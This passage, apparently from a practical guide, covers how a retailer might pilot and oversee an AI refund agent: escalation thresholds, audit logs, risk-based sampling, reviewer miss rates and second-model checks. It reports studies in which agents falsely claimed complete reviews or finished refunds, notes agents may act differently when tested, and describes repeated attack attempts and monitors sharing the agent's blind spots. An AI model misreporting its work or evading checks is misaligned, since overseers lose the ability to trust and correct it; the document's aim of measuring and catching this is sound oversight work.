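One option is to count a more common event that precedes the rare one. Bishop (2016) replied to the driving study in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* He suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will still protect people in self-driving cars. He estimated that a million miles would be enough, or 10,000 miles each for 100 cars. The retailer can count how often the payment system blocks the agent from refunding more than £500, which shows how often the agent depends on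 the limit.

The retailer can also concentrate its tests where serious errors are most likely. Suppose disclosures can happen only when two customers share an address, which is true of 2% of requests. If the agent handles 1,500 of these requests without a disclosure, the disclosure rate is below 0.2% among them and below 0.004% among all requests. Showing the same overall rate with ordinary requests would take 75,000 of them. But the calculation fails if the other 98% of requests can also cause disclosures, so it depends on the agent's permissions as much as on the tests.

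Researchers are developing more general ways to estimate rare behaviour. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that works up to severe behaviour through a series of milder stages. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) requires access to the model's weights, which a retailer using a commercial model usually doesn't have.

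### What a clean record leaves open

Some failures may appear only after the pilot. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examined eight weeks of incidents in an AI agent system already in use. Thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks prevented none of the new kinds of failure, although they stopped 87% from recurring. The best detector was a person reading the system's output.

The pilot's error rate also doesn't apply to people trying to deceive the agent, because they can keep trying, while ordinary customers write once. If a trick works once in 1,000 attempts, somebody who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) found that attacks that seemed ineffective sometimes produced harmful answers when repeated often enough.

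The number of cases a pilot needs depends partly on whether an attacker can build on earlier attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a case in which an agent attempting a dangerous four-step task has failed ten tests of each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, those tests are enough to show that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, they are enough to show this for only ten attempts. A fraudster who learns from each refusal is closer to the agent that keeps its progress.

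An agent may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, and a clean record can't rule this out.

Nine weeks in spring include no Christmas rush and probably no postal strike, so the upper limit of 0.15% doesn't cover such periods.

Finally, one fault can affect many customers at once. If the order system starts showing the wrong delivery dates, the agent may refuse every refund until somebody notices. A fault that occurs once a year has only about a one-in-six chance of falling within a nine-week pilot, and handling more requests per week would not raise that chance. To limit overpayments from such faults, the retailer has to rely on the hourly cap and the £10,000 daily ceiling. Those limits don't catch wrongful refusals, which pay out nothing, so the retailer also needs an alarm that stops the agent when its refusal rate suddenly rises.

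## When should the agent hand a case to a person?

The hourly cap and the refusal alarm stop the agent after many requests have gone wrong. Escalation passes a single request to a person, ideally before the agent gets it wrong. At the refund desk, the agent hands the hard quarter of requests to an employee, so the retailer has to decide how the agent recognises them and what happens when the employee takes over.

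### What can trigger an escalation

A fixed rule, such as the £500 limit, is the most predictable trigger. Rules work well on amounts and dates but less well on language. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 400 invented healthcare episodes and added keyword rules for contradictions, missing facts and danger signs. The rules reduced missed escalations in the benchmark, but in a separate test of 30 phrases they recognised every original wording and none of the paraphrases. One rule, meant to find a numb arm, matched "pharmacy, lot number" because those words contain "arm" and "numb". A retailer that escalates on the word "injury" will likewise miss a customer who writes that a kettle burned her hand.

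An agent that hands over a case when it is uncertain can catch problems that nobody foresaw, provided it notices them. Coding agents often have a tool for asking the user, but according to *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) they rarely use it at the right time and fill the gaps with confident assumptions. Zheng and colleagues told their models to look for missing and conflicting information, and said that a missed escalation was worse than a needless one. The models still missed between 32% and 97% of the required escalations. One model asked a clarifying question in 70% of the cases that required escalation and escalated only 10%. The percentages matter less than the kind of mistake, because a single researcher wrote the reference answers and the models are much smaller than those most companies would use.

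A separate monitor, usually a second AI model that reads the conversation, can watch for things the agent ignores, such as a customer's growing anger. But it may also miss the same problems the agent misses. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had models from three companies predict whether coding agents would complete 100 difficult tasks. Before the work began, the three models made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Buying the monitor from a different supplier therefore doesn't guarantee an independent opinion.

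Customers can ask for a person, but this trigger misses everyone who doesn't know that something went wrong, and customers who received a refund they weren't owed have no reason to ask. Requests also tend to come late. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025), which presents a design for agents that predict their own failures, recommends that the system start the handover before a frustrated customer has to ask repeatedly.

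A supervisor may notice trouble that no rule describes, but can't read every conversation closely and may step in at the wrong moment. *HAS-Bench* (2026) audited 13 tasks that human involvement had harmed. An AI judge attributed seven failures to people intervening too early and six to redundant or distracting input.

Using several triggers catches more cases but also produces more false alarms. If each of five independent triggers goes off needlessly on 3% of routine requests, staff receive 14% of those requests unnecessarily, at a cost of almost £2,000 a month. The customer service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) handles this by using signals only to propose a handover, which a fixed policy then accepts or rejects. The policy should always accept some escalations, such as those for a suspected disclosure of a customer's data.

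### The threshold

How doubtful a request must be before the agent passes it on depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the agent's decision is wrong and q the chance that a person's decision on the same case would be wrong. Let c be the cost of having the person handle it, and L the loss from an error. If the agent decides without review, the expected loss is pL. If it escalates, the expected cost is c + qL. Escalation is cheaper when pL > c + qL, and dividing by L gives:

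escalate if p > q + c/L

The agent's own £0.50 does not appear because the retailer pays it either way.

| Request | Staff error rate (q) | Handling cost (c) | Loss from an error (L) | Escalate above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2.4% | £4.67 | £40 | 14% |
| Hard | 8.8% | £10 | £40 | 34% |
| Hard, costly error | 8.8% | £10 | £500 | 11% |

If an error on a hard request cost less than about £11, the threshold would exceed 100% and escalation would never pay.

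A threshold of 34% is lax. It lets the agent decide a request that it has a 30% chance of getting wrong, because the £40 covers only the retailer's own costs. If the retailer also counted a £50 refund that the customer wrongly loses, L would be £90 and the threshold would be 20%. An agent can also stay below the threshold on every request and still fail the pilot, since the non-inferiority margin applies to its average error rate. The retailer has chosen not to put a price on serious errors, so those need a fixed rule instead of the formula.

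The reasoning goes back to *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which described the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may decline to classify a doubtful input. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes: the system should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds 1 − c, where c is the penalty for declining divided by the penalty for an error. If the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the system must be more than 80% sure. This is the retailer's formula with q set to zero, which assumes that the person who takes over never makes mistakes.

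Later work on "learning to defer" dropped that assumption. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed that when deferring has no extra cost, a system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right. Its method trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that the classifier can concentrate on cases the expert handles badly. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) added the cost of deferring. It proved that a cheap model should pass a case to an expensive one when the gain in accuracy exceeds that cost. The formula above is the same rule with an employee in place of the expensive model.

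They also showed that the first decider's confidence is a poor guide when the second decider is good at only some cases, because low confidence will also send it cases it handles no better than the first. If nobody can reliably determine the right answer, escalation costs money and gains nothing. The refund desk might waste staff time this way on goodwill payments. Escalation is worth more when the employee can find out something the agent can't, for example by calling the customer.

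The value of q should come from the requests the agent would pass on, which are likely to be harder than average. In the earlier comparison, the agent passed 60 awkward requests to staff, who got nine of them (15%) wrong. If such requests also take 20 minutes each, the threshold for them is 40%.

### When the agent misjudges its own chance of error

The formula requires the true value of p, but the agent can supply only an estimate. A well-calibrated agent, for example, is wrong on about 10% of the decisions to which it assigns a 10% chance of error. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that a constant bias in the estimate shifts the threshold by the same amount, and that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias. If the refund agent understates its chance of error by 20 percentage points, it will escalate hard requests only when the true chance is above 54%.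 It will therefore act on a hard request with a true chance of 50%, which costs £20 on average, £6.48 more than the £13.52 cost of escalating.

Biases of that size occur. When Kaddour and colleagues had models review finished coding work, the GPT model estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% of the attempts succeeded. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini, and 61% and 27% for Claude. Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful, since confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs, and by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

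An organisation can use recorded outcomes to correct the level of such estimates. For the GPT model, this reduced the average gap between stated and actual success from 42 percentage points to one. But the correction does not change how the cases are ranked, and the ranking was poor. In random pairs of one successful and one failed attempt, the model had rated the successful one higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If an agent ranks its decisions almost at random, no threshold can separate the good ones from the bad.

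Training may improve the ranking. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model's confidence at each step on the final outcomes of recorded tasks, and the same measure rose from near 50% to between 68% and 85%. The tasks were simulated, so a refund desk would still have to measure its own agent.

Even if a model estimates its accuracy correctly, it may use the wrong threshold for escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to make predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and told them how accurate a simple forecasting rule was in each case. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same family. Neither size nor architecture predicted this threshold.

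They also told two models that a wrong decision cost four times as much as an escalation, the same ratio as the refund desk's £40 and £10 on hard requests. GPT-5-mini then chose correctly between acting and escalating 76% of the time, up from 65%, and 87% of the time when it also reasoned for longer. Qwen3.5-9B barely improved until it received both the costs and time to reason. Newer models may behave differently, so it makes sense to measure the threshold again with each one. It is safer still to have the agent report an estimate and let ordinary software apply the threshold.

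Shadow running provides the data to check that estimate. The agent states a chance of error for each request and records a decision, and the judges then establish which decisions were wrong. Suppose a month of routine requests gives this result:

| Agent's average stated chance of error | Requests | Errors | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,700 | 54 | 2% |
| 3% | 240 | 24 | 10% |
| 8% | 60 | 27 | 45% |
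| All | 3,000 | 105 | 3.5% |

The agent is badly calibrated, but it ranks the requests well. If the retailer took the stated figures at face value, the agent would escalate nothing, because even the last group would fall below the 14% threshold for routine requests. The measured error rate in that group is above even the 40% threshold for awkward requests, so the software should escalate whenever the agent states a figure as high as those in that group.

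If staff handle those 60 requests and get nine wrong, total errors in the agent's arm fall from 105 to 87, an error rate of 2.9%. The gap with the staff's 2.4% shrinks from 1.1 percentage points to 0.5, so passing one request in fifty to staff brings the observed difference within the margin. The financial gain is only about £120 a month. With only 60 requests, the agent's true error rate in this group could be anywhere from 33% to 58%. As with any change to the agent, the retailer has to confirm the improvement on new requests.

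One correction may not suit every kind of decision. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy was close on average, at 80% against an actual 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low for some kinds of case and up to 27 points too high for others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that Chow's single threshold is not the best when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The refund desk could use one threshold for payments and another for refusals.

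### Alibaba's experiment

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied escalation with real customers on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent and 345 to work without it from 15 to 31 August 2024. The study covers 680,676 chats and compares each worker's results with the two weeks before Alibaba introduced the agent.

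The agent received only standardised problems, which made up less than 10% of chats. Workers watched its chats while handling their other chats. One monitoring program checked for frustration and another for requests beyond the agent's abilities. A worker could also take over at any time, and whoever took over finished the chat.

| Effect of the agent | Eligible chats | Other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
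| Duration | −15% | −2% | −3% |
| Repeat contact within seven days | +2.3 points* | +0.2 points* | +0.3 points* |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | −0.41 | +0.09 | +0.06* |

\* Not statistically significant.

Wang and colleagues estimated the changes in duration on a logarithmic scale and report the log changes as percentages, such as 16.8% for the eligible chats. The tables here convert them to actual percentage changes.

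They conclude that the agent had little effect on repeat contact, their measure of whether the problem was solved. For the eligible chats, that conclusion is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about half a point to a rise of five points. When they repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, repeat contact rose by a statistically significant 2.5 points. An organisation that had set one point as the largest acceptable rise could not have passed this agent.

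The results varied greatly with the kind of escalation. Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that people had handled alone, based on factors such as the type of problem, the tone of the customer's first message and the worker's record.

| Kind of escalation | Share of agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, found by the monitor | 44% | +21% | +0.4 points* | −0.01* |
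| Emotional, found by the monitor | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Started by the worker | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points* | −0.52 |
| None | 35% | −48% | −0.6 points* | −0.86 |

\* Not significant at the 5% level.

A person could rescue a request that was beyond the agent's abilities, though the chat took longer. Rescues mostly failed when the monitor had reported an angry customer. These emotional alarms tended to come late in the chat, after frustration had built up, while technical alarms and workers' own interventions came earlier. Workers also took less initiative after an emotional alarm and sent fewer messages, an average of 8.9 compared with 10.0 after a technical one. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort because they saw little chance of recovery.

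The timing explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because Alibaba randomised workers rather than the moment of takeover. The emotional group is also defined as customers who became frustrated, while the matching used only how customers sounded at the start. Some of the matched customers would have stayed calm with anyone, which makes the agent's chats look worse. Pay may also have contributed, since the quality bonus apparently did not apply to eligible chats. A pilot could test timing directly by randomly assigning customers to a handover at the first or second sign of frustration.

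The chats without an escalation were the fastest, and their customers contacted the company again about as often as customers served by people. But these customers gave much lower ratings, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the agent's style of communication. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports another Alibaba experiment, in which AI only drafted diagnoses and solutions for staff. Average ratings rose in that experiment, and repeat contact did not change.

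The agent also had a benefit on the chats it took no part in. Workers with the agent switched away from each of these chats slightly less often and spent six fewer seconds on other things, and customers rated these chats 0.09 points higher. The gain is small, but these chats were 94% of the total. A pilot that measured only the agent's own cases would have shown the damage to ratings but not this benefit.

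Alibaba built the agent in May 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. A current agent would probably escalate fewer chats than this one, which escalated 65%, so these effect sizes are a poor forecast for a new pilot. But even with a better model, a person would still find it hard to take over from an agent that has already annoyed the customer.

### Designing the handover

*Agentic Metacognition* recommends giving the person taking over a readable summary of the conversation, the customer's details and everything the agent has tried or done. The customer should be told that a person is taking over and why, and should not have to explain the problem again. At the refund desk, the list of completed actions matters most. If the agent has already approved a payment that is still on its 24-hour hold, an employee who doesn't know this may pay the customer twice.

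A summary written by the agent can contain the same misunderstanding that caused the problem, so the employee taking over the case should also see the original messages and what triggered the escalation. It is better to withhold the agent's proposed decision until the employee has decided, because they may otherwise simply accept it.

A poor handover also raises the cost of escalating. Technical escalations at Alibaba made chats 21% longer. If hard refund requests took 21% longer after a handover, c would rise from £10 to £12.10 and the threshold from 34% to 39%, so the agent would have to keep more doubtful requests.

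Once the agent escalates a request to an employee, it should stop acting on that request and should not get it back. How fast the employee must respond depends on the reason for the escalation. An angry customer in a live chat may need an answer within minutes, while a missing receipt can wait until the afternoon. If nobody responds in time, the money should stay where it is and the customer should hear when to expect an answer.

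The employee also needs the authority to do what the agent can't, including paying more than £500, allowing an exception to the policy and reversing what the agent did. If the employee has to ask a manager, the customer waits again during a second handover.

### When too few people are available

The refund desk receives about 25 requests an hour. Three employees working only on hard requests can together decide nine an hour, so the agent can escalate at most 36% of requests before a queue forms. It normally escalates 25%, which leaves some slack. On the day after a holiday, when 50 requests arrive an hour, escalating the same share sends staff 12 or 13 an hour. By the end of an eight-hour day, about 28 customers are waiting, enough to occupy the staff for another three hours.

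Lykouris and Weng (2024) argue in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* that fixed thresholds are inefficient because both arrivals and staffing vary. They studied social media posts that an algorithm can send to human reviewers. Their rule sends a post for review only if the loss this avoids exceeds the delay it causes to other posts. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. A fixed limit on escalations works in much the same way, because limiting the share of cases passed on is equivalent to raising the penalty for each one, as Jitkrittum and colleagues show.

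Suppose that at busy times each further escalation costs the retailer £6 in delays to other customers, raising the cost of escalating a hard request to £16. The threshold rises from 34% to 49% if an error costs £40, but only from 11% to 12% if an error costs £500. The agent should therefore make room in the queue by keeping more of the requests where an error would cost little, and escalate those where an error would cost a lot almost as often as before.

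The agent therefore makes more errors on the desk's busiest days. The retailer might prefer to let customers wait, and it must do so for requests that a fixed rule reserves for staff. During the pilot, the same staff also have to review the agent's decisions. Approving its 19 routine decisions an hour takes 75 minutes of staff time, which is more than one full-time employee can provide.

### Missed and needless escalations

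An agent that escalates everything never misses a case that needed a person, but the retailer would pay £26,000 a month, £2,000 more than without the agent. One that never escalates makes no needless escalations, but it also hands over none of the requests it will get wrong. The escalation rate alone can't distinguish a good agent from a bad one either, because an agent that escalates 25% of requests may be choosing the wrong ones.

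Two measures are therefore necessary. Recall is the share of cases needing a person that the agent escalated, and precision is the share of its escalations that needed one. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), which describes an agent that questions customers and routes them to the right team, reports that both exceeded 90%. Zheng and colleagues combined the two kinds of mistake in one score, weighting a missed escalation five times as heavily as a needless one. Their keyword rules and thresholds cut missed escalations to between 12% and 24%, but escalated 7% to 17% of the cases that did not need a person. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the two mistakes are weighted, which the retailer can base on its own costs.

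Judging single cases by their outcome is misleading. The agent would have correctly decided 33 of the 60 requests in the last group of the shadow run. Escalating those 33 looks needless in hindsight, but nobody could have identified them beforehand, and the group's 45% error rate justified escalating all 60. Similarly, the 78 errors on the other 2,940 requests were not all missed escalations, since both of those groups were below the threshold.

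The judges can find missed escalations by sorting the decisions by kind of request instead of by the agent's confidence. The agent that wrongly refused every return of a sale item may have been entirely confident each time, and a trigger based on its own doubt would then never have fired.

Staff can't discover this from the requests that reach them. Lykouris and Weng call this problem selective sampling, because people see only what the algorithm sends them, and their remedy is to send some cases for review just to learn from them. The refund desk needs a sample of the requests the agent kept, as well as the agent's recorded decisions on those it handed to staff.

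## How should the agent's decisions be checked?

To check a sampled decision, the refund desk needs a record of what the agent saw and did. The record is good enough if someone who wasn't involved could reconstruct the decision from it months later without asking anyone.

### What the log must hold

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes what investigators need to find the cause of an incident: a log of all inputs and outputs for each component, documentation of the system, and details of its tools. For the refund desk, this means keeping six items.

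| Item | What the retailer records | What a stranger can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Customer's messages, order record and refund policy as they stood at the time | Whether the agent had wrong or missing facts |
| Tool calls | Every lookup and payment instruction, with the reply and the time | Whether the agent opened the delivery record |
| Agent version | Exact model, settings and software release | Whether errors began with an update |
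| Instructions | The full standing instructions, word for word | Whether a clause was ambiguous |
| Approvals | Reviewer, what the screen showed, time spent, verdict | Whether anyone had time to read the request |
| Outcome | Payment or refusal in the payment system, later reversals and complaints | Whether the customer got the money |

The retailer has to copy the order record into the log, because a link would open the current record, which may have changed since the agent used it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving agents, proposes also recording where any outside data came from and how much autonomy the agent had at the time. In a pilot with several levels of review, an investigator can use the level of autonomy to determine whether a person should have caught the mistake.

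Ordinary software should write the log, and the agent's account should have no permission to change it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* gives six months as the minimum time to keep logs. The supplier may delete its copy sooner; Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. The retailer therefore needs its own copy. Because that copy will contain many names and addresses, few people should be able to open it, and incident reports should quote a redacted version.

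Before the agent handles its first live request, the retailer can give ten logs from shadow running to someone in another department and ask them what the agent decided and what information it used. A log is incomplete if that person has to ask the refund desk about it.

### Why the agent's explanation is weaker evidence

If asked why it refused a refund, the agent might say that the delivery record showed a late return, even if it never opened that record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) similarly distinguishes the plan and report, which are text the agent wrote, from the log, which lists the tool calls it carried out.

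In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents' reports of their work disagree with the logs. They asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and used the logs to see which files the agents had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had read even one line of it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had not opened every file. In 53% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 28% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything.

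Nothing in the instructions encouraged the agents to lie, and all the files fitted within each model's limits. The refund agent may do much better because a refund request involves far fewer documents. The retailer can still compare the agent's explanations with its tool calls in the same way.

Agents can also report actions that never happened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined simulated customer service conversations, including refund requests. When agents failed at an airline or retail task, they told the customer it was done in 45% to 48% of cases, or about one in ten of all conversations in those two fields. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, so the rate may have fallen. The retailer can catch this kind of error without a reviewer by having software check every refund the agent promised against the payment system's records each night.

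The agent's stated reasons are still worth keeping as leads. A stated assumption that sale items are never returnable would point an investigator to the misread clause. But a correct decision doesn't prove that the reasons are true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a report can misdescribe the work even when the task succeeds.

### Sampling by risk

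A random tenth of the 3,000 routine decisions would include only about 20 of the 200 refunds above £200, where a mistake can cost the most. The retailer could instead check all 200 of those and a small random sample of the rest. Suppose a month of such checks gives this result:

| | Decisions | Checked | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-value | 200 | 200 | 16 | 8.0% | 16 |
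| Others | 2,800 | 140 | 4 | 2.9% | 80 |
| All | 3,000 | 340 | 20 | | 96 |

Dividing the 20 errors by the 340 checks gives a raw rate of 5.9%. This is far too high, because most of the checks went to the riskier decisions. Only one in 20 of the other decisions was in the sample, so each error found there has to count 20 times:

(16 + 4 × 20) ÷ 3,000 = 3.2%

The raw rate can also change when the agent stays the same. If the retailer doubled the random sample to 280 and found eight errors in it, the raw rate would fall to 5.0%, while the weighted estimate would stay at 3.2%.

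The 340 checks cost £680 and found 20 errors, whereas 340 random checks would have found about 11. But the estimated error rate for the whole month is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 7.2%, because most of the estimate is based on four errors. Estimating the error rate of the other decisions to within one percentage point would take about 770 checks. Risk-based sampling therefore suits routine monitoring, but the main tests of the pilot need the larger numbers of checks calculated earlier.

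How much checking an agent needs also depends on how easily people can pick out its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

If the retailer replaced the 140 random checks, which found only four errors, with more checks of suspicious cases, it would have no estimate for 2,800 decisions. Weighting cannot make up for decisions that had no chance of selection. Risk rules also cover only the risks that somebody thought of. A rule based on payments would miss an agent that wrongly refuses refunds on every sale item, because the retailer pays nothing on those requests. A fraudster who works out that the retailer checks refunds above £200 can avoid that check by asking for £190.

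As with the random draw between agent and staff, software should pick the random sample, but only after the agent has decided.

### How often reviewers miss errors

All these estimates assume that a reviewer who looks at a wrong decision will notice the error. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that tested this assumption for approvals given before the agent acts. An outside research firm had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asks its user for permission before it runs a command. The firm replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

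If refund reviewers did no better, the retailer would spend £6,000 a month on approvals and stop about 14 of the agent's 105 errors.

Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing these approvals with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not damage anything of their own. Real users approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, perhaps because they find a plan easier to judge than a command.

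An earlier Anthropic study is harder to interpret. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of 9% compared with 5% for new users. Some may have switched from approving each step to watching the work as a whole.

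In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. They told participants that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, which gave them more reason to look closely. In 71 of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed those checks, and participants fixed it in 28. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers whether they were sure would not have exposed most of the missed defects.

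Participants who knew the programming language well caught more defects, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This is a reason to choose reviewers for the refund desk who have decided many refunds themselves. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

Reviewers' judgements also depend on when they see the agent's decision and how much work it takes to reject it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises research showing that people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI system's wrong suggestions less often when correcting took extra work. A refund screen that lets reviewers approve with one click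 but makes them fill in a five-field form to reject would therefore favour approval.

Some approval screens show too little for a careful review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found 31 in which the approval request did not show the user what the command would do. The refund screen should show the order, the customer's own words, the relevant policy clause and the exact payment, because a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary can't find a mistake in it.

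### Remedies and their costs

In a *blind second review*, an employee decides the request without seeing the agent's decision, and software compares the two decisions. Each review takes the full 9 minutes 20 seconds, so the 140 random checks cost £653 instead of £280. The extra money is best spent on those checks, because missing an error there lowers the estimated number of errors by 20, while missing one among the high-value decisions lowers it by one. As with the judges, a third person settles disagreements.

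*Planted errors* measure how much the reviewers catch. Airports do this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. The retailer could copy 50 old requests, attach wrong decisions and mix them into the month's reviews, keeping them disconnected from the payment system. Reviewing them costs £100, plus the time to prepare them. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real mistakes, including wrongful refusals, or the measured detection rate will be too high. The retailer could reuse errors that judges found during shadow running.

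Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, though perhaps not for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. These samples are small, but they suggest that one planted error a month would do little to keep reviewers alert. Reviewers should know that the retailer plants errors. The measured detection rate applies only while the retailer keeps planting them.

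*Time limits* address the decline in reviewers' performance over a session. Fifty reviews of four minutes each take more than three hours, but nobody knows whether refund reviewers tire at the same point as the coding testers. The retailer can test this by comparing how many planted errors reviewers catch in the first and last hours of a shift. *Rotation* between reviewing and deciding requests would also give reviewers a break and keep up their knowledge of the policy, but the retailer would have to train more people to review, and each change of task would take a few minutes.

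Requiring reviewers to wait before they can approve takes fewer resources, but they may not use the time to examine the decision. Asking them to review more decisions may even make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a fixed resource, so each unnecessary approval request leaves less of it for the dangerous ones.

### Correcting the error rate

Suppose the reviewers catch 40 of the 50 planted errors, a detection rate of 80%. The errors they found in the agent's work are then probably only 80% of the errors in the decisions they checked, and the corrected estimate is:

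3.2% ÷ 0.8 = 4.0%

The limit for ordinary errors on routine requests is 3.4%, so the correction moves the estimate from just below the limit to above it. With 40 of 50 errors detected, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 66% to 90%, which puts the corrected estimate between 3.6% and 4.8% even before allowing for the small sample. If the same reviewers measured the staff's error rate, the retailer has to correct that too.

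Dividing by the detection rate assumes that reviewers never mark a correct decision as wrong. A more general formula, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, trace to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, allows for false alarms:

true error rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If reviewers marked 1% of correct decisions as errors, the estimate would be 2.2 ÷ 79, or 2.8%, instead of 4.0%. When errors are rare, a low rate of false alarms can distort the estimate more than a high rate of missed errors. The simplest solution is to have a second person confirm each reported error, which takes less than an hour and a half a month for 20 reports.

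### Checking with a second model

A second AI model can check every decision. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, and its performance did not decline over a session.

But like the monitors used for escalation, a second model may fail on the same cases as the agent. If both misread the clause about sale items, the second model will approve all 20 of the wrongful refusals in the earlier example. Even if it caught all 15 of the agent's other errors, it would find only 43% of the total. A person may not catch the errors it misses either. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that it blocked.

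Models also do badly at some kinds of checking. Advani tested whether five of them could distinguish conversations in which the agent had completed the task from those in which it only claimed to have. Given one of each, the best model could pick the false claim 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models gave too much weight to confident wording, and giving them a full description of the task did not solve the problem. A simple statistical classifier trained on the agents' closing messages did better. If people reviewed the 10% of conversations it ranked as most suspicious, they would see 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% using the best model. But half of its alarms were false, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

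A retailer can't assume that its own checker would produce either result, because these were older models and spotting a dangerous command may be easier than noticing that a refund never happened.

The share of decisions that a model marks as wrong is also a biased estimate of the agent's error rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a model that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. If the agent's true error rate were 3.5%, this model would mark 12.1% of its decisions as wrong, and most of those would actually be correct.

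Prediction-powered inference corrects this bias with a small sample that people have also marked. The retailer takes the model's error rate on the decisions nobody checked, and subtracts the amount by which the model overstated the rate in the sample:

estimate = model's rate on the rest − (model's rate in the sample − people's rate in the sample)

Suppose the model flags 93 of the 2,660 lower-value decisions that nobody checked, or 3.5%. In the random sample of 140, it flags five, including the four that people found wrong, so it overstates the error rate there by 0.7 percentage points. Subtracting that from 3.5% gives an estimate of 2.8%. This is close to the 2.9% from the sample alone, but the standard error falls from 1.4 points to 0.8. Without the model, people would have to check about 440 decisions to get the same standard error.

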